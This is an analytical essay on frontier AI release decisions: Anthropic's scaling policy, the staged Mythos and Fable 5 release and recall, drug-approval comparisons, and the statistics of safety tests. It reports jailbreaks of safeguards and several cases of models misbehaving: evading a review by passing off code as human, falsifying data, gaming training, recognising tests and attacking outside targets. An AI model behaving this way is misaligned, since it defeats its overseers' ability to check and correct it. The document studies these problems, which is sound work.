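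A model meets the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If hardware and better methods together normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

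### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, argues that a safety promise works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He thinks the old policy's demand for better filters was both, but its apparent demand for protection against state hackers was not achievable. Anthropic's leaders thought the relevant capabilities could well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without a pause, possibly of years, or limits on deployment tight enough to have much the same effect.

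He doesn't rule out pausing alone, but he objects to promising it in advance because he doubts that anyone can specify when it would help. A pause might alert governments to the danger, but in the political climate of early 2026 he thought it more likely to make Anthropic look alarmist while competitors used the opening to raise money and recruit. He also thinks that a company near the front of the race is better placed to propose that everyone slow down. These are political judgements from someone who works for the company, and the opposite prediction about a pause is also reasonable.

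Karnofsky also expected Anthropic to be more candid about its risks once admitting them carried no penalty. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this statement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement fits Karnofsky's prediction, although a company selling shares also has legal reasons not to hide such information from investors.

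Earlier statements had disclosed less. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and Zinner notes that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Removing the penalty for an admission did not settle how the company should interpret a borderline result.

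### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, first reacted to version 3.0 rather negatively but later became more positive. They compared three choices open to Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used its exemption for competition, but that would have given it a reason to call the added risk small even when it wasn't. They preferred the third choice, which was to drop the promise openly and explain why. They also welcomed the public safety goals, the reporting on models used inside the company and the pledge to try to match competitors' better safeguards.

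The incentive they describe remains under the new policy, since Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small. Anthropic now needs approval from the board and the trust when that argument is central to its case, so staff may prefer to argue that the absolute risk is low. Outsiders would have to examine both claims.

Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without adopting the new reporting. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. They think it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals with little sacrifice, or required the board to approve any deployment above a set capability level. Board approval would bring it closer to the military rule, which requires more senior approval for larger risks.

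Other critics object mainly to the broken promise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Defenders reply that the old policy always had an exemption and that Anthropic had said the policy would change. Karnofsky adds that he would have expected a new kind of policy to undergo fundamental revisions.

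The exemption is only a partial defence. Williams and Freund found that the original version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where any developer had passed, or would soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put the exemption in a footnote but described the policy on its opening page as a public commitment. Williams and Freund say that the company failed to correct people who thought the policy was binding. The complaint is therefore fair about the impression Anthropic gave, even though the text allowed exceptions.

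Anthropic still paused after dropping the promise. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build and safeguard their systems. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even under the old policy. But a pause on general release still allows restricted access and internal use, and a company that chooses to pause can also choose when to end the pause.

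## The view that release can proceed in stages, under conditions

The third view favours conditional release, in which the developer widens or withdraws access as the missing evidence comes in. By contrast, supporters of a hard gate and people who weigh benefits against risks both tend to treat release as a single decision, made on the evidence available before launch.

The main argument for staged release is that some evidence doesn't exist until people use the system. Nobody can count real attempts at misuse before release, and testers can't anticipate every harmless request that a filter will wrongly block. Use also reveals behaviour that tests miss. Before launching the model Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reviewed 886 cases in which its own staff had used a nearly finished version. In nine of them, the model worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, it tried to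 pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review, but a permission check stopped it.

A small group of trusted users produces little evidence about attackers, though. Suppose the developer of the invented model improves its filters and needs about 300 attempted attacks, all stopped, to show that they now meet the 99% criterion. If vetting has cut attempts to 100 a year, this takes three years. General access would bring 300 attempts in under four months, but if the filters still stop only 95%, about 15 would get through, causing 0.3 expected harms. The developer would do better to pay outsiders to attack the system while access is restricted, and to use the restricted stage to learn about false alarms and legitimate needs.

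### Terms to settle before launch

A sound conditional release needs five terms in writing. For the invented model, they might look like this.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Who gets access | Organisations whose identity, purpose and security the developer has checked |
| Which uses are blocked | Help with biological weapons, and nearby research questions |
| What evidence the developer owes, and by when | 300 attacks by outside testers, all stopped, within 90 days |
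| What finding ends the release | One attack method that works on many tasks, one confirmed case of serious misuse, or a missed deadline |
| Who may lift the conditions | A board committee or outside reviewer, not the team selling the product |

The deadline should end access automatically. Otherwise a developer that never produces the evidence keeps its release, and has little reason to hurry.

The conditions also have to fit the criterion the system missed. Vetting users helps when the danger is misuse, but it does much less if the model might sabotage its users' work. Some shortfalls call for more work before any wider release, as when OpenAI delayed its model Astra.

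### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic released its Mythos models in stages in 2026. On 24 February it gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability could help defenders repair software, but also help attackers break in.

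On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. About 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, but only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the company's release policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose thresholds don't cover cyberattacks.

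In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software blogger Willison quotes the company's April statement that it wanted to deploy such models widely, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try those safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. The cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were weak. An automated attacker could still complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, compared with 5% under the next set of safeguards.

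That next set came with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted and was released only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic explained most of the conditions in its launch announcement.

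| Condition | Concern it answered |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 | Attackers could find and exploit software flaws, or automate several stages of an attack |
| Most biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 4.8 | Well-funded groups could seek help with very dangerous research, using questions that medical researchers also ask |
| Suspected distillation goes to Opus 4.8 | Others could train models on Fable 5's answers and release them without safeguards |
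| Limits on help with building frontier AI models | Other developers could speed up without matching safeguards |
| Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days | Some attacks spread over many requests, so no single request reveals them |
| Only vetted partners get Mythos 5 | Defenders need the cyber abilities that Fable 5 blocks |

Using Opus 4.8 as the fallback is clever because it was already public, so its answers give an attacker nothing new, and an ordinary user who mistakenly triggers a filter still gets a competent reply. Anthropic reported that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But the protection depends on the filters detecting the request. On one test of writing exploits for browser flaws, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

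### The risk that remained

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons to be "low, but higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty. It concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for replacing scarce weapons experts, but said this judgement was much less clear than before. One reason was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist.

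Anthropic also acknowledged that a determined attempt by a highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Filters on customers' requests would not apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. The company rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible, and the risk from misaligned actions by its models as very low, though higher than before Mythos Preview.

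The evidence on the cyber filters was incomplete at launch. Anthropic expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) within a few hours that worked for single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it through a whole long task. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. Other testers had less success, but many of them tested similar filters on Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 itself.

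Of the five terms, Anthropic was precise about who got access and which uses it blocked. It was vaguer about the evidence it still had to provide, and promised a fuller analysis of the weapons risk in a "forthcoming" Risk Report without giving a date. The launch announcement named no finding that would end general access. If a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most dangerous tasks at once, became public, the company planned to update its defences quickly. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's filters on its own, but it planned to widen access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government.

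### A recall after three days

The missing stop rule soon mattered. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

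Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. Anthropic's later tests found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws. If so, the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government's letter had given no details of its concern, so outsiders had little information with which to judge the dispute.

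The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also catches more harmless coding requests. Anthropic and its partners began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it.

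Such a scale would have been more useful before launch, when the company and the government could have agreed on a score that would trigger a recall. Even for the worst cases, the draft's only promise is immediate mitigation, not withdrawal. The moving baseline is a problem here too, because the scale compares jailbreaks with existing tools, so the same jailbreak will score lower once rivals release more capable models.

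### Medicines sold before proof

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed conditional release of some drugs since 1992, under a programme called accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness before anyone has confirmed that it helps patients live longer or better, if the company shows that the drug has an effect, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict that benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails or the company doesn't run it diligently.

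In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) used FDA records and published trial results to trace 129 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. For the 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up, they checked whether the confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life.

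Only 20 of the 46 drugs, or 43%, had been shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so it lifted the conditions on at least nine without that evidence. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. A drug without a proven survival benefit may still work, since survival trials are slow and the FDA also accepts measures such as the time before a cancer grows. But doctors had prescribed many of these drugs for years without knowing whether they had either benefit.

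Withdrawing a drug's approval can take years, even after a failed trial. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 its confirmatory trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and speeds up withdrawal. Both changes would suit AI. Outside testing should start before a conditional release does, and the developer should agree in advance to a quick way of ending the release.

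The comparison with drug approval is inexact in several ways. The FDA is independent of the company and decides whether the evidence is sufficient, whereas Anthropic set most of its own conditions and judged whether it had met them. A drug trial looks for a benefit that researchers can measure in a few hundred or thousand patients. An AI developer often needs to show that a rare catastrophe won't happen, and a year without one is only weak evidence of that. The drug also stays the same during the trial, but Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with version 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, so evidence about one version may be out of date before it is complete. However, a hosted model is far easier to withdraw than a drug. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and began removing access the same day.

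### Whether the conditions erode

Critics of staged release expect commercial pressure to gradually weaken the conditions. The Mythos sequence gives them some support. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated in early June that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the robust safeguards needed for general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may have been almost ready, since staff had worked on them for months, but an outsider can't tell which result changed the company's judgment.

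Anthropic introduced a rule that traffic be kept for 30 days to catch attacks that spread across many requests. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that in September the company designed a replacement that stores the data on the customer's own systems. It then let eligible customers go without retention until the replacement was ready. Whatever the commercial reason for this exemption, it leaves a gap in the protection during that period.

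Defenders of staged release can reply that they plan to loosen safeguards as evidence comes in. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Research questions in the life sciences still went to an Opus model. Version 5.1 could look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. The company had also tightened its cyber filters in June, which had some drawbacks for its customers. Narrowing a filter after seeing which harmless requests it catches is a good use of early evidence. This reasoning supports the change to the biology filters, but not the retention exemption.

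### Who gets in first

Vetting tends to favour large companies, which have security teams and contacts to help them pass it. Project Glasswing began with some of the world's biggest technology firms. It had about 200 organisations after adding 150 in June, but Anthropic itself thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the journalist Kelsey Piper points to another concentration of power, since a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project.

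Starting with the biggest firms makes sense because when Microsoft repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. Smaller organisations can also benefit without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes putting Mythos 5 inside a product that scans customers' code, along with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Since October, individuals on paid plans have been able to apply to use some of the restricted cyber abilities through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

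However, access has narrowed geographically. The June expansion covered organisations in more than fifteen countries, but in September Mythos 5.1 was open only to American ones. A developer could answer much of this objection by publishing its entry requirements, basing them on need and security instead of size, and letting rejected applicants appeal.

### Users as test subjects

Early users help test the product, perhaps without knowing it. Nolan (2026) quotes Anthropic's Penn acknowledging that the filters might block some harmless requests at first and that the company would improve them after launch. Meanwhile, customers were paying twice the standard price of Opus 4.8. That seems tolerable because Anthropic announced the problem and told users whenever another model answered.

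Anthropic treated AI developers differently at first. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, in which the company said it would limit Fable 5's help with building frontier models in ways the user could not see, for example by altering prompts. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher whose experiment failed could not have known whether the hidden limits were the cause. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". By 11 June it had switched to a visible fallback.

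Telling users about the conditions doesn't help people who never use the model but could be harmed by its misuse. A hospital can't opt out of being attacked the way a patient can refuse an unproven drug. The best reply is to have a public body test the system on their behalf before each stage. Anthropic promised in June to give the US government early access to its models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them before broad release. The promise is voluntary, and it covers only models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security.

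## How much a failed criterion says about real risk

The three views disagree on four questions: how much danger a failed test indicates, whether disclosing the remaining risk helps anyone act on it, whether monitoring after release works quickly enough, and whether a developer can undo a release that goes wrong. All three start from test results, so it matters how closely those results reflect real risk.

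### False alarms and false comfort

Most release tests measure a proxy for harm, such as the share of virology questions a model answers correctly. A model can fail a criterion but add little real danger, perhaps because something other than a lack of knowledge was holding attackers back. A dangerous model can also pass, either because the test is weak or because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

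The chance that a model that fails a test is dangerous depends partly on how rare dangerous models are. If 50 in every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also fails 20% of the safe ones, then 45 dangerous models and 190 safe ones will fail. Only about 19% of the models that fail would be dangerous.

| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dangerous models | 45 | 5 |
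| 950 safe models | 190 | 760 |

Of the 235 models that fail, only 45 are dangerous, so about four in five failures are false alarms. A failure still raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 19%, and a pass lowers it to under 1%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real figures for any AI test.

Anthropic's May 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 include what looks like a false alarm. Human experts averaged 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images, and Anthropic treated a model that matched them as having reached the threshold for that test. Claude Sonnet 3.7, already on the market with lighter safeguards, scored above the experts. Anthropic decided that the test had become too easy to be informative and relied on other evidence. That decision may well be right, but discounting a test once models start reaching its threshold comes close to rewriting the criterion.

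### What a clean result can rule out

If a model fails each of n independent trials with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this bound in 1983. A system that passes a long run of tests without a failure can still fail many times once millions of people use it.

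| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request are not 300 independent trials. A model that refuses 300 blunt requests may also comply with a slightly different one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get past safety training. Attackers also repeat whatever works, so a method that one tester in 300 finds could soon account for most real attempts.

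Kaur also calculates how far a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. If the model passes 520 tests, the number in the well-known public set AdvBench, the chance of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. A single failure among those tests would instead raise it to about 61%, so in this case a failure is more informative than a pass.

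At higher failure rates, a test run with one failure can still be reassuring. Suppose a model's true failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If it passes all 520 tests, the chance that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. If it fails one, the chance still falls to about 13%, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five. A criterion of "no failures" would therefore reject the model even though the result makes the higher rate less likely.

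For very rare harms, larger tests soon stop helping. A clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers need other kinds of evidence for any harm in this range, but doesn't claim that biological weapons fall in it, since nobody has measured the rate.

Skilled attackers can provide some of this evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. That team's failure to break a model is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. If the team also breaks 90% of safe models, its results don't help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If a developer reports only how often attacks succeeded, readers can't tell a real alarm from a false one.

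### "Cannot rule out" at Anthropic

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 shows how a company can act on an ambiguous result. Its policy at the time required the stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards unless the company could show that the model was well below the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Most of Anthropic's tests could only rule a capability out. A model that does badly on them is probably well below the threshold, but one that does well may still be unable to help with a real weapon. Showing that a model has the capability takes harder tests, usually with human participants. Of the seven developers listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported such a trial by July 2025.

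In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Compared with the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
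| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but the groups were so small that the 2.8 threshold was well within the margin of error. At the extremes of the stated margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. A measured ratio of 5 was also impossible in practice, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

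Other evidence was mixed too. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where a score below 50% would rule the capability out and one above 80% would count as ruling it in. But every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how an advantage in a written exercise translates into real danger, since an attacker also needs materials, persistence and hands-on laboratory skill.

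Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards. It applied them as a precaution and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. It released Sonnet 4 with the lighter safeguards. OpenAI likewise tightened its controls on Astra when it thought the model might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability, but by launch it had concluded that the model did reach that threshold.

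More testing hasn't resolved this kind of doubt. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The same month, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that its safety case would not rest on that judgement alone.

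Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the automated tests for them to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a subjective survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace a junior colleague. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer. Five people first gave a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them to clarify, four chose the lowest option and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but warned that following up only with the worried respondents could bias the result.

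METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based that agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but some of the best evidence for it appeared only after the release.

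Anthropic has since assessed some models by comparing them with models it had already assessed. In July 2026, it based its risk assessment of Claude Opus 5 partly on the finding that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5. This saves a lot of testing, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

### Models that recognise a test

A larger sample doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when researchers were testing it. The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much this can weaken the evidence from a good score.

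OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes findings from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the very high setting. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour did not provide "substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction.

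OpenAI also ran a more realistic test, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. The tools were simulated, and an automated monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with serious misbehaviour | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks where the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

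In the original traffic, which came from several models, the awareness rate was 0.76%. OpenAI checked whether awareness explained Astra's better result by leaving out every task in which either model had voiced it. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This is decent evidence of a real improvement, but the check can only exclude tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

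The monitor detected no cases in the most severe category, in which a model acts as part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 55 in a million such tasks, even if the monitor misses nothing.

Awareness of being tested can also cause false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and if it attacks only when it is right that the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. But the institute pointed to real incidents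 in which other developers' models wrongly described part of their surroundings as simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits.

### What each view can take from this

The statistics favour a hard gate for rare catastrophes. Even a clean test result cannot show that such a harm is rare enough, so a developer with a failed or ambiguous result has little basis for calling the risk low. As with Opus 4, a company can also act on its doubts and still release the model. However, a rule that applies whenever a developer cannot rule out danger will cover more models as they improve. Once every new model scores well on the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, the rule no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest.

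People who weigh benefits against risks can fairly argue that many failed tests are false alarms, but they base their own estimates of residual risk on the same tests. A developer that dismisses a failed test as a poor proxy for real risk has not shown that the risk is low. It needs other evidence to estimate the risk before weighing it against the benefits.

METR's reasoning about Opus 4.6 strengthens the case for staged release, since public use provided evidence that testing had not. This reasoning works best for abilities people would notice and talk about. Researchers who automated their field would probably publish the fact, whereas a group that got help with a weapon would hide it.

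### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Developers could settle part of this dispute by comparing test results from before a release with what happens afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did so for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving users about its tools. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

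The simulation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common much better than a standard safety test did, which used prompts that had caused trouble before. Where the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the standard test 54%, barely better than chance. The comparison covers only nine kinds of banned content over a few releases, so the exact percentages could easily change. Still, it suggests that a worse score on a set of hard prompts may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

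The simulation's predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Across all categories and releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates the simulation's accuracy, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model predicted rates about as well overall. The simulation was more useful where rates had changed, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

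In one forecast, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Under a criterion of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed comfortably on the forecast and then exceeded the limit more than threefold. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce. They also found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still informative forecasts, so outsiders could run similar checks without a company's private data.

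However, the study measures misbehaviour rather than harm. A deceptive answer may hurt nobody, and one useful answer to a competent attacker could do more harm than thousands of lesser failures. No comparable study of harm seems to exist. Researchers could start with fairly common harms, such as fraud or computer intrusions. They could record the test results of many models before release and count confirmed cases afterwards. For catastrophic harms, they would need a substitute for counting cases, such as laboratory trials in which novices attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills.

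Even with good data, safeguards would complicate the comparison. Developers often strengthen safeguards before releasing a model that failed a test, so a dangerous model may cause no harm because the safeguards worked. The failed test will then look like a false alarm unless researchers account for the safeguards and the attempts to cause harm that those safeguards stopped.

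## What is disclosed about remaining risk, to whom and by when

When a developer releases a model that misses a criterion, its staff know the test results, the weaknesses in the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. Everyone else depends on what the company chooses to publish or must disclose by law. Regulators generally learn the most, users and business customers get a shorter account, and the people an attacker might harm receive no direct notice.

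### Seven things a reader needs

An outsider needs seven pieces of information to judge such a decision. The table gives them for the invented model, whose safeguards were required to stop 99% of attacks.

| Item | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| The criterion | Safeguards must stop 99% of serious attempts at misuse. We set this figure six months before testing. |
| The result | They stopped 950 of 1,000 test attacks, so the true rate in testing is probably between 93.5% and 96%. |
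| The gap | Five times as many attacks get through as we wanted, which could mean 0.8 more harms a year. |
| Who accepted it, and why | The chief executive, against the advice of two safety reviewers, because hospitals need the model now. |
| The safeguards relied on | Refusal training and a filter on answers. Some attacks beat both. |
| The conditions of safe use | Customers must keep the filter on and check the identity of their own users. |
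| What would reverse the decision | More than 5% of attacks getting through in any monthly retest. |

The date of the criterion matters because it shows whether the company changed the figure after seeing the result.

Little of this information would help an attacker. The main exception is a detailed account of the attacks that work. A company can reasonably give that account to a regulator and leave it out of the public version. Security is a poor reason to withhold the name of the person who accepted the risk, or the finding that would reverse the decision, because neither exposes a weakness in the model.

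### What users and business customers receive

Ordinary users mostly rely on the system card and on notices inside the product, like the one that tells Fable 5 users when another model has answered. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets a legal minimum for what a developer must publish with a new frontier model. The developer's transparency report, which can be a system card, must include the model's release date, languages, intended uses, general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

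Business customers get the same public documents, plus whatever they can negotiate in a contract. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will give some of them more, by requiring the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and the human oversight it needs. The duty falls on the company selling the hiring tool, which may have to get the information from the maker of the underlying model.

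These customers will have to wait, though, because the duty that was due to apply from 2 August 2026 has been postponed. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

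### The Model Report to the AI Office

The fullest account goes to the EU's AI Office. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must send it a Model Report containing every test result relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use the samples to see what a score of, for example, 72% meant in practice. The company must also describe the limitations of its safeguards, attach any available reports from outside evaluators and outline how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

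The report must justify the release in detail, including the safety margins, and explain how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. If one occurs, the company must update the report and repeat the full risk assessment, which could lead it to restrict or withdraw the model.

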